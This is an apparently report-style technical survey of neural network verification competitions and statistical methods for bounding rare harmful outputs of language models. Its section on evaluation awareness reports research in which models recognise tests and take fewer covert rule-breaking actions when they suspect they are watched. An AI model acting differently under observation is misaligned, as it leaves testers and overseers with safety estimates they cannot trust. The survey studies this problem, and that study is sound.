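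The stronger tools are becoming easier to access. MATLAB, a widely used engineering program, has had an interface to α,β-CROWN since its first 2026 release, and MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* demonstrates it with an example. Trying several tools may also help. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a thesis chapter on neural network verification, found that the leading verifiers tend to solve different cases, so none consistently dominates the rest.

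Vibecheck, the runner-up, is a sign that building a verifier now takes much less work. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Vibecheck had no detected errors in the main track and finished well ahead of tools that researchers had developed for years.

### Why size is a poor guide

α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2026 benchmarks show how misleading a network's size can be on its own. The table includes the time limit per case (an average for VGGNet16, the image generators and the drone controller).

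| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Settled | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 27 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 116 seconds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 100 seconds |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45 | 480 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 100 seconds |
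| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 | 17 minutes |
| VGGNet16 images | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 20 minutes |

The tool settled every case for VGGNet16, the largest network, but left more than a third open for vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters. The gap is partly due to an uneven comparison. The tool gets twelve times as long for each VGGNet16 case, and some of the VGGNet16 properties allow only a single pixel to change. The transformer benchmark also excludes the easy cases.

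A network's architecture also affects how hard it is to verify. Once a tool has split a ReLU, each half is exactly a straight line. Transformers, which also underlie language models, use exponential functions and multiply together quantities that all depend on the input. Splitting the resulting curves makes straight-line bounds tighter but never exact. Even these transformers are simplified, with two or three layers and an easier normalisation step than usual, and they classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test pictures correctly.

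The traffic-sign networks are hard to verify for a different reason. They round intermediate values to −1 or +1, so a tiny change in the input can flip a neuron from one to the other. The tools proved none of the 45 properties; they found violations of 36 and left the rest undecided.

A tool can split the input set directly only when there are few inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs once gives 32 boxes, while doing the same for 3,072 inputs gives a number of boxes with 925 digits. Verification can therefore be manageable for image generators with up to 68 million parameters when only five inputs vary.

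The difficulty of a proof also depends on the property being proved. The drone controller has just 275 parameters, but on the question of whether it keeps the aircraft stable, PyRAT settled only 8 of the 80 cases that α,β-CROWN finished. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites networks to have more neurons whose inputs can be positive or negative, which makes the proof harder even though each network still computes exactly the same function.

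A verifier can also have a high success rate on very modest properties. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 cases on MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, but those properties cover only camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

### When a proof tool is wrong

Anyone can check a "violated" verdict by running the network on the counterexample that comes with it, but a "holds" verdict normally comes with no such evidence. VNN-COMP's organisers rarely know the right answer in advance, so they treat "holds" as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

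In 2025, the organisers noticed a problem with that rule. The same counterexample could break a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, because different hardware rounds arithmetic differently. The organisers therefore scored everything twice. They counted 62 errors across all tools when they required an exact violation, and 495 when they allowed a discrepancy of one millionth.

| Tool | Errors, exact rule | Errors, with tolerance |
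|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

SobolBox's total is not very surprising, because the tool mostly samples a network's outputs and its developer calls its "holds" verdicts unsound. Under the exact rule, NNV appeared to prove 190 of 200 image properties and took first place on that benchmark, ahead of α,β-CROWN. When the tolerance was applied, 19 of those proofs were counted as errors. NNV's developers say it sometimes uses a method with only probabilistic guarantees on larger networks, which may explain the errors.

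Both counts are imperfect. The exact rule can discard a genuine counterexample because of rounding, while a tolerance can admit one that lies slightly outside the permitted inputs. The benchmark SoundnessBench helps show which is closer. In 2025 a hidden violation had been planted in every case, so any verdict of "holds" was wrong. The exact rule still awarded points for 30 such verdicts, 18 from CORA and 12 from NeuralSAT, and the tolerant rule caught all of them.

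For 2026 the organisers fixed the software used for checking and allowed no tolerance on the inputs. A counterexample whose output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001 now earns full points, but it can't count against a rival tool's verdict of "holds", so contradictory verdicts can both score. On a cruise-control benchmark with 50 cases, α,β-CROWN proved 34 and Vibecheck refuted 17. These add up to 51, so the two tools must have disagreed on at least one case, yet neither lost any points.

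The 2026 error counts range from zero for five tools, including PyRAT and Vibecheck, to 955 for Agate, a newcomer whose developer blames a late bug that garbled its counterexamples. Excluding Agate, the organisers detected 180 errors, about 0.7 percent of the definite verdicts. α,β-CROWN made one of these errors on SoundnessBench, a benchmark its own team had proposed.

These error totals mix false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. The difference matters for safety because a false proof lets a dangerous system through, while a bad counterexample only wastes an engineer's time. The totals also leave out errors that nobody caught. The tool ACT declared that all 200 vision-transformer properties hold, while the next best tool proved 123. ACT received full credit because nobody found a counterexample, but its result is hard to believe given that it settled only a quarter of the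 CIFAR-100 cases.

A better remedy is for tools to output a certificate that records the proof. For the network at the start of this section, the certificate would list the two halves of the input range and the bound on each. A short, separate program could confirm that the halves cover the whole range and that the bounds are right. People would then have to trust only the checker, which matters more as AI writes more of the verifiers. But a hard proof may have a vast number of pieces, and the certificate has to record them all. Ladner and colleagues cite several research projects on such certificates and name certificates as a long-term goal for the competition, which does not yet require them. A certificate about ideal arithmetic would still leave the gap between the theoretical network and the one that runs on real hardware.

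### Networks that steer physical systems

A proof about ACAS Xu shows which advice the network gives in a certain situation. It doesn't show that the aircraft stay apart, because that depends on how they move after the advice and on what the network recommends next. To prove that they stay apart, a verifier has to analyze the network and the physical system together as a closed loop.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a friendly competition for such systems, with four tools and 12 benchmarks. The organisers don't rank the tools. One benchmark concerns a car with automatic cruise control. Its network has five layers of 20 neurons and chooses the car's acceleration every tenth of a second. The car ahead suddenly brakes, and the property is that for the next five seconds

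distance ≥ 10 + 1.4 × own speed

The cars start 79 to 100 metres apart, and the rule requires a gap of about 52 metres at the initial speed of about 30 metres per second. The verifier encloses every possible starting state in a set. It then calculates every acceleration the network might choose, uses the equations of motion to move the whole set forward by a tenth of a second, and repeats this 50 times.

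Each enclosure is slightly too large, and the next step starts from the enlarged set. If every step inflated the set by 5 percent, it would be more than 11 times its true size after 50 steps, and the tool might report that a collision is possible when it isn't. This is a major reason why the benchmarks use small networks and narrow starting conditions. In one benchmark, a small vehicle has to reach a target within ten seconds, and a proof covers only starting positions whose first coordinate lies between 9.5 and 9.55.

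Another benchmark models a collision-avoidance system together with the pilot who receives its advice. Once a second, nine small networks issue advice on whether to climb or descend. The property to be proved is that two aircraft never come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The pilot may respond with any of several accelerations, and the proof has to cover all of them. This property is much closer to what passengers care about than a property of a single network, but proving it depends on more assumptions, including that the other aircraft keeps flying straight.

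The tools can also model the control loop differently. One of the four, immrax, can't represent a controller that updates at intervals, so it analyses each system as if the network reacted continuously. Its proof about the benchmark's car therefore applies to a slightly different system from the one the benchmark specifies.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Instead of waiting for better tools, developers can train a network with the proof in mind. In certified training, the developer calculates bounds on the network's outputs for a whole region around each training example, and adjusts the weights to improve the worst case within those bounds. One common recipe minimises a mixture of two losses:

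(1 − λ) × loss on the worst attack found + λ × loss on the worst case the bounds allow

A larger λ puts more weight on what a tool can prove. The resulting network tends to have fewer neurons that need splitting but lower accuracy.

Ladner and colleagues give results for six image classifiers trained with a method of this kind. The four below sort small pictures into ten categories. The permitted change applies to every pixel and is measured on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. "Proved" is the share of test pictures that the network provably classifies correctly under every permitted change.

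| Permitted change | Network | Accuracy | Proved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 steps | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8 steps | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8 steps | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Ordinary networks have scored above 95 percent on these pictures for years. The provably robust networks are therefore around 10 percentage points less accurate at a tolerance of two steps and nearly 40 points less accurate at eight, although differences in network design may account for some of the gap. A company might accept the smaller loss for a component that does one narrow job, but buyers are unlikely to want a classifier that is wrong 43 percent of the time, even if its robustness is provable.

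Because the tool timed out on some properties, the results don't settle whether the wide network in the second row is less robust than the narrower one, as it appears to be. If every timed-out property holds, the wide network's share rises to 74.6 percent, against 72.6 percent for the narrower network. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts reached the 1,000-second limit without an answer, using about 35 days of machine time in total.

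### Counterexamples that may not matter

A correct counterexample shows that a network violates the formula, but the competition's rules don't address whether anyone who knows the subject would call the violation a failure.

The safeNLP benchmark shows how wide the gap can be. It concerns chatbots that should recognise when a user asks whether they are human or asks for medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list. For each sentence, the benchmark uses several rewordings and the smallest box that contains their lists. The property to be proved is that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 418 of these properties and refuted 662.

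A counterexample here is a point in a box, given by 30 numbers, and it may not reveal a real mistake. There may be no sentence that produces those numbers, or the sentence may mean something else, in which case a doctor would see no mistake. The proofs also don't cover a new rewording if it falls outside the box. An office agent's filter for confidential text would have both problems if its developers verified it this way.

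The inputs tested in physical systems may also be unrealistic. In a benchmark on electricity grids, the verifier varies power demand around a realistic pattern, but the designers acknowledge that the variations don't exactly match physical laws. A grid engineer might dismiss some of the violations because such demand can't occur. Image benchmarks, by contrast, can treat minor and serious errors alike. CIFAR-100 has separate labels for maples and oaks, and confusing them violates robustness just as much as mistaking a bicycle for a tank.

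Developers could estimate with little effort how many counterexamples are real failures by showing a sample to people who know the field. If a tool reports 200 violations and experts accept 15 of a random 50 as real failures, about 30 percent of the reports deserve attention. The other 70 percent are mathematically correct but are false alarms in practice, so the specification probably needs rewriting before anyone retrains the network.

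## Statistical testing and the number of tests it needs

Systems the size of a language model are hard to verify with proof tools. Statistical testing is easier to apply to them because a tester needs only the system's outputs and an oracle to judge them. However, it supports a weaker conclusion than a proof does, and showing that failures are ten times rarer takes about ten times as many tests.

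### When no test fails

Let p be the probability that the office agent leaks a confidential file while handling one request. If the requests are independent, the agent handles n of them without a leak with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean run would be surprising if p were large, and the usual convention is to rule out every p that makes a clean run less than 5 percent likely. The largest value left satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

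p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

with 95 percent confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The same reasoning works for failures per hour, with hours of operation in place of requests.

| Limit on the failure rate | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| One in a thousand requests | 2,995 requests |
| One in a million requests | About 3 million requests |
| One in a billion hours | About 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years |

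Running three million requests is feasible but demanding. At the rates in the office agent's invented record, it would take 40,000 chip-hours, plus 7,000 person-hours to read doubtful cases, which is about a year's work for four people.

A test with no failures also can't distinguish one low failure rate from another. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, give an example in which the language model Qwen3-8B must write code that compares two secret tokens. It fails if it writes a plain comparison, because the running time can then reveal information about the secret. In 2,000 runs each, the original model and a version with extra security training typically produce no failures. The upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.15 percent for both, so the tester can't tell whether the training helped. Determining this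 took a few hundred thousand runs.

### When some tests fail

If x of n tests fail, the standard method is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply to harmful answers. Its lower limit L and upper limit U solve

P(x or more failures, if p = L) = α/2

P(x or fewer failures, if p = U) = α/2

where α is 0.05 for 95 percent confidence. Three leaks in 3,000 requests give an interval from about 0.02 to 0.29 percent.

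With no failures in n tests, the lower limit L is zero and the upper limit U is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. This is higher than the one-sided limit of 3/n because half of the permitted 5 percent error is assigned to the lower limit. Anyone comparing published limits needs to know which version the testers used, since 3,000 requests with no failures give a two-sided upper limit of 0.12 percent and a one-sided limit of 0.10 percent.

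A company can allow a few failures if it runs more tests. To show a leak rate below one in a thousand with the one-sided limit, it needs about 4,700 requests if it allows one leak and 6,300 if it allows two. It has to choose the number of allowed leaks before testing starts. If it starts with 2,995 requests and extends the test to 4,700 if it sees one leak, an agent with a true leak rate of one in a thousand passes nearly 8 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

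The lower limit, L, is often uninformative for rare failures. Nazeri and colleagues sampled answers to one prompt at two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. They saw no harmful answers at the lower temperature, so L stayed at zero. They saw four at the higher temperature, and the interval jumped each time. They then compute lower limits that hold with certainty by exploring the tree of possible answers.

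### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, uses similar counting to set a threshold. Say the company has 199 known leaks, and its mail filter gives each one a suspicion score. The company then blocks every message that scores at or above the tenth-lowest of these scores. If the next leak comes from the same source as the 199, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, so the chance that it will score below the threshold and be missed is at most 10/200, or 5 percent.

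The method works even if the filter is a huge network that nobody understands. But the 5 percent is an average over all leaks, so if paraphrases are rare, the filter could stop nearly every attachment and still miss most paraphrases. The method also needs a lot of data to guarantee a low miss rate. A rate of one in a million takes about a million known leaks.

### Why testing alone can't show one failure in a billion hours

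Decades ago, aviation engineers faced the limit in the last row of the table, one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that this limit still leaves about a one in ten chance that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has such a failure within 30 years. Because an aircraft has many critical systems, the limit is not unreasonable for each one.

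In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester should expect to wait for one failure. For a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions, the wait is about 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. These waits are longer than the table suggests, partly because the system is ten times as reliable as the one in the last row.

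Testing still takes too long when programmers fix bugs along the way. Butler and Finelli looked at a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98 percent to 0.08 percent per input as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

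A system that acts rarely but runs quickly is an exception, because a short test can cover years of its decisions. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. They set this case aside because aircraft controls handle ten or more inputs a second, but it matters more for AI. For example, an AI system that approves one large payment a day could be tested this way, but only if the oracle can judge each payment just as fast.

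The argument has held up well. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the engineering standard IEC 61508 recognises that such levels are very hard to demonstrate by probabilistic testing, even though the standard highly recommends this testing for the most critical software.

Hardly anyone requires a chatbot to fail no more than once in a billion hours, but an ordinary failure rate can still be alarming at high volume. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests. At a billion requests a day, a rate of one harmful answer in a million produces 1,000 harmful answers a day. The total also depends on whether "failure" means only harmful text or also includes gibberish, so testers should define the term before calculating.

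### Adding prior evidence

The usual reply to the 1993 argument is that engineers don't start from ignorance. They know how a team built the system and how its predecessors performed, and Bayes' rule can combine this knowledge with test results. Littlewood and Strigini prefer the Bayesian calculation themselves. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

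((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

where a and b describe the engineer's belief before the test. An engineer with no useful prior knowledge can set a to 1 and b to 0. A system that has run for 1,000 hours then has an even chance of running for 1,000 more.

With a kept at 1, b acts like a number of failure-free hours that the engineer credits to the system before the test. To conclude after a 1,000-hour test that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours, the engineer needs b = 999,000, so the test supplies only a thousandth of the hours that support the conclusion.

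A more cautious calculation requires one prior judgement and assumes the worst about everything else. Let θ be the engineer's confidence, before testing, that the failure rate is at most ε. After n clean tests, the confidence that it is at most r, the highest acceptable rate, is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − r)ⁿ]

When r is one in a thousand and ε is one in ten thousand, a θ of 90 percent reduces the number of clean tests needed for 95 percent confidence from 2,995 to 830. If θ is only 50 percent, the company needs 3,270 tests, so the prior judgement does not reduce the testing required.

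The reply works when the prior is strong, but a strong prior is hard to justify. A record of success gives only limited support. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes out of ten still leave about an 8 percent chance of failure. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between software products. A new language model may differ from its predecessor in size, data and training method, so a prior of 90 percent would be difficult to defend.

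### Estimating failures too rare to see

Researchers have also tried to estimate rates too low for ordinary sampling to measure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem in three small transformers. They asked how often random text of a given kind makes the model choose one particular next token (a word or part of a word). To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each kind of text. They then selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

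One approach, importance sampling, finds inputs that make the target more likely and oversamples them. It then corrects the count, so that an input drawn 1,000 times too often counts for a thousandth each time. The other approach extrapolates from the network's internal signals without finding a failure. Its best version splits each signal into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them to turn 65,536 real runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

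Importance sampling did better, but Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) scored the methods on the same data without that adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, which is about the worst mistake a safety test can make. Extrapolation tended to overestimate. A new method, which approaches the rare event through a series of likelier steps, was less biased, but extrapolation scored best whenever the scoring penalized underestimates heavily. A tester therefore has to decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate before choosing a method. All of these results concern single tokens from tiny models, a much simpler case than an agent leaking a file.

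In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked with full-sized models on a more practical question: if a few hundred requests produce no dangerous answer, what will tens of thousands produce? For each request they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then extrapolated from the ten highest values using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record events such as floods.

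Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. The method assumes that −log Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that Q(100) is 1 in 10,000 and Q(1,000) is 1 in 1,000. Using natural logarithms, −log Q(n) falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases in n bring it to 3.9, so the worst request in 100,000 should have an elicitation probability of about 2 percent.

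To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72 percent of the time.

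The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent, the remaining 28 percent must have missed by an average factor of around 3,000 or more. A developer could reasonably use such forecasts to decide where to look harder, but a release decision shouldn't rest on one of them. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because this takes little compute. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the forecasts were right 75 percent of the time about whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

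Later work measures elicitation probabilities with fewer samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent of them when it gave its single most likely answer. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74 percent. To avoid so much sampling, the researchers altered the model's internal signals to make it less safe, sampled from the altered model, and reweighted the results. This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

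The 74 percent may be too high, because another language model judged the answers. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, and each request gets 10,000 answers, it will flag at least one answer for about 63 percent of requests even when the model is perfectly safe.

Reichherzer and colleagues get around this with a strict oracle, a program that recognises the insecure comparison. They reverse the effect of the safety training until failures become common, measure the failure rate there, and use the probabilities of the failing answers to estimate the rate after safety training. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. With about 1,000 judged answers, the method could estimate rates near one in 100,000. It requires full token probabilities from the model before and after safety training, so a customer who rents a model can't use it.

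*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) objects to importance sampling because it provokes failures on purpose, which is harmless in a text file but can do harm in a machine that moves. The paper instead trains agents so that a small set of tasks is enough to forecast their worst case.

### Independence and representative inputs

The zero-failure formula uses the number of independent tests, which is often far smaller than the size of the test set. If testers write 100 templates and fill each in 30 ways, but the office agent treats all versions of a template alike, the 3,000 requests amount to 100 tests, and the limit is 3 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Real test sets fall in between. Sampling 10,000 answers to one request reveals very little about other requests. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

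The tests also have to resemble future use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a figure from one environment to another. A crude way to allow for change is to assume that the system fails on every request of a kind that the tests left out. If such requests make up a share w of future use, the limit on the failure rate rises from U to (1 − w)U + w. For the office agent, a limit of 0.1 percent becomes 2.1 percent if a new chat tool brings in 2 percent of requests. This is very pessimistic, but without further tests the company has no better guarantee.

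Attackers add to the problem because they look for inputs that fail. By the same formula, someone who can repeat a request with elicitation probability p needs about 3/p attempts for a 95 percent chance of success. If p is one in 10,000, that means about 30,000 attempts, which an attacker can automate. Jones and colleagues simulated only attackers who don't learn from their failures, and they didn't test changes in the kind of request. A test of attacks can still support a statistical claim if it defines the attackers, for example as hired specialists with 40 hours each. The claim then covers people with similar skills and tools.

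### Tests that the model recognises

All of these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. Wu and Hilton mention that a model could look for clues about its situation and behave well only in training. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a random test as more likely to be a test than a random real case 83 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the human comparison group reached 92 percent. Newer models are probably better at this.

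Recognizing that it is being tested also changes a model's results. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3. But the models' written reasoning often showed awareness of being tested, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions. An unknown part of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

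As Reichherzer and colleagues note, the same study found no deliberate misgrading by the retrained o4-mini in 2,800 runs. The zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 0.11 percent on the misgrading rate, but only for situations that the model treats like that test. If the office agent recognised 90 percent of its 3,000 tests as tests and behaved perfectly in those, only the other 300 would be informative, and the limit would be 1 percent. If it recognised all of them, the tests would set no limit. Testers can leave fewer clues by replaying real requests, but the most dangerous situations hardly ever occur in real use, so testers have to invent them.

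## Bounds on how often a language model gives a harmful answer

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so testers usually need to know how likely a harmful answer is. They can estimate this probability by sampling answers, with some chance of error. Testers who have access to the probabilities the model calculates can also work out how likely any given answer is. They can then use these results to calculate bounds on the probability of a harmful answer that have no sampling error.

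The model builds an answer one token at a time. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer t₁…tₙ to a prompt x is the product

P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | x, t₁…tₙ₋₁)

The probability of a safe answer is the sum of these products over all the answers that the oracle accepts. A model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has more than 10¹⁶⁵ possible 32-token answers, which is too many to add up. The branch-and-bound tools for classifiers don't solve this problem, because they handle a range of inputs with a fixed output for each, whereas here the input is fixed and the output is random. The problem is manageable because a few short answers often account for most of the probability.

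### How BEAVER searches the answers

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes advantage of this. The tool stores answers in a tree, where each path from the root is the beginning of an answer. The ends of the paths, called the frontier, are complete answers that the oracle has accepted or rejected, and branches that are still open.

1. BEAVER starts with an empty answer, which has a probability of 1.
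2. It picks the open branch with the highest probability.
3. If the branch is a complete answer, BEAVER runs the oracle on it. Otherwise it runs the model once and adds a branch for each possible next token.
4. It updates the limits and returns to step 2, until every open branch has a probability of at most ε, the tolerance, or the computing budget runs out.

The lower limit on the probability of a safe answer is the total probability of the accepted answers. The upper limit is 1 minus the total probability of the rejected answers. The true probability lies between these limits because the open branches could still lead to accepted or rejected answers.

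Suppose an outsider asks the office agent for a confidential price list. The agent refuses with probability 0.7, attaches the file with probability 0.2, and begins "Let me check" with probability 0.1.

| After this step | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 |
| The oracle accepts the refusal (0.7) | 0.7 | 1 |
| The oracle rejects the attachment (0.2) | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| "Let me check" splits into a refusal (0.06) and a leak (0.04) | 0.76 | 0.76 |

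If BEAVER stops before the last step, it bounds the agent's chance of a safe answer between 70 and 80 percent. Resolving the open branch gives the exact chance.

Opening the most likely branch first also minimizes the number of branches opened to reach a given tolerance. A branch can never be more probable than the branch it grew from, so any method has to open every incomplete branch with probability above ε, and BEAVER opens only those. To save memory, it discards very unlikely tokens and counts their probability as if they led to safe answers, which keeps the upper limit valid but makes it slightly looser.

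Rejecting bad answers early also helps. In an example by Wadhwa and colleagues, a model is asked for a list of files and answers with computer commands, and the oracle rejects any command that deletes files. With a tolerance of 0.08, eight forward passes give limits of 0.58 and 0.91 on the chance of a safe answer. Rejecting forbidden commands at their first word saves three passes and lowers the upper limit to 0.83. If the requirement is a 90 percent chance of a safe answer, this changes the verdict from "open" to "risky".

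### Results on five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The three tasks tested whether a model would reveal email addresses from a leaked collection, write insecure code or produce toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts, which combined a request with instructions designed to make the model misbehave. A prompt counted as risky if the chance of a violation was above 10 percent, and as safe otherwise. The table gives the number of risky, safe and open prompts.

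| Model | Email addresses | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

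A model's rank depends heavily on the task. Qwen3-4B did best on toxic text but did about as badly as Gemma-3-12B on code. BEAVER left 6 percent of the email prompts unresolved, compared with 46 percent of the code prompts.

BEAVER certified more prompts as risky than a sampling method with the same budget did, 7.6 times as many on toxic text but only 1.2 times as many on code. On email addresses, the two methods found almost the same number, although sampling needed about 13 times as many forward passes.

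The figure of 7.6 is less impressive than it sounds because the sampling method also had to produce limits that hold with certainty. It therefore added up the probabilities of the different answers it drew, and drawing the same answer again added no information. Ordinary statistics would do much better. If seven of ten sampled answers are toxic, the 95 percent lower limit on the rate is about 39 percent, far above 10 percent. Ten answers of 32 tokens take at most 320 forward passes, while BEAVER averaged 595 per prompt on Gemma-3-12B. For prompts that produce toxic answers this often, BEAVER's main advantage is that its verdict avoids the 5 percent risk of sampling error.

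The checks require modest computing resources. Each code or toxicity prompt took about two minutes to check. The researchers checked 32 at once and finished all 300 in under 25 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, or two for the largest model.

The verdict "safe" is weak, however, because it allows a violation in up to one answer in ten. Narrowing the limits takes much more computation. For Qwen3-4B on code, tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the average number of forward passes from about 220 to 6,100, but only reduced the average gap between the limits from 39 to 15 percentage points. The office agent's highest acceptable leak rate is 0.1 percent, so a 15-point gap is too wide to show that it meets the requirement.

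Restricting the model's choice of tokens makes verification easier. When Qwen3-4B chose only among its 20 most likely tokens, and other settings also favoured likely tokens, the average gap on code fell to about 1 point. The number of safe prompts rose from 53 to 189, while the number of risky ones hardly changed. A company that controls these settings can verify the model as it will run, but the result doesn't apply if someone downloads the weights and changes the settings.

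### Searching for harm directly

Nazeri and colleagues search the same kind of tree but try to find harmful answers first. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to a prompt, average the model's internal signals for each set, and use the difference between the averages as a direction that tends to lead to harm. The search favours branches that are probable and whose signals point in that direction. The total probability of the harmful answers it finds is a lower limit on the probability of harm. If the direction is misleading, the search finds less of the harmful probability, but the limit is still correct.

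In four experiments with a budget of 1,000 tokens each, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, so its lower limit was zero. The guided search usually found some, and its lower limits ranged from zero to about 1.3 in a million. In the case where that lower limit was highest, sampling gave an upper limit of 10 percent, which is about 75,000 times higher, and the true rate could be anywhere between the two. A developer learns that harm is possible and gets examples to train against, but cannot tell whether harm is common enough to matter.

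This method can show that a model is risky, but it can't show that a model is safe because it gives no upper limit on harm. A search that finds nothing may have missed harmful answers. Wadhwa and colleagues ran their own version of the method on two models, with 50 prompts per task. It certified 12 code prompts as risky for one model and 13 for the other, while BEAVER certified 19 and 18. On toxic text, it certified 6 and 20, while BEAVER certified 8 and 47.

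That comparison favors BEAVER because a violation with a probability above 10 percent is often near the top of the tree. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would never open a branch with a probability of one in a million. The guided search might open such a branch, so it is better for looking for rare harm.

### From one prompt to a set of prompts

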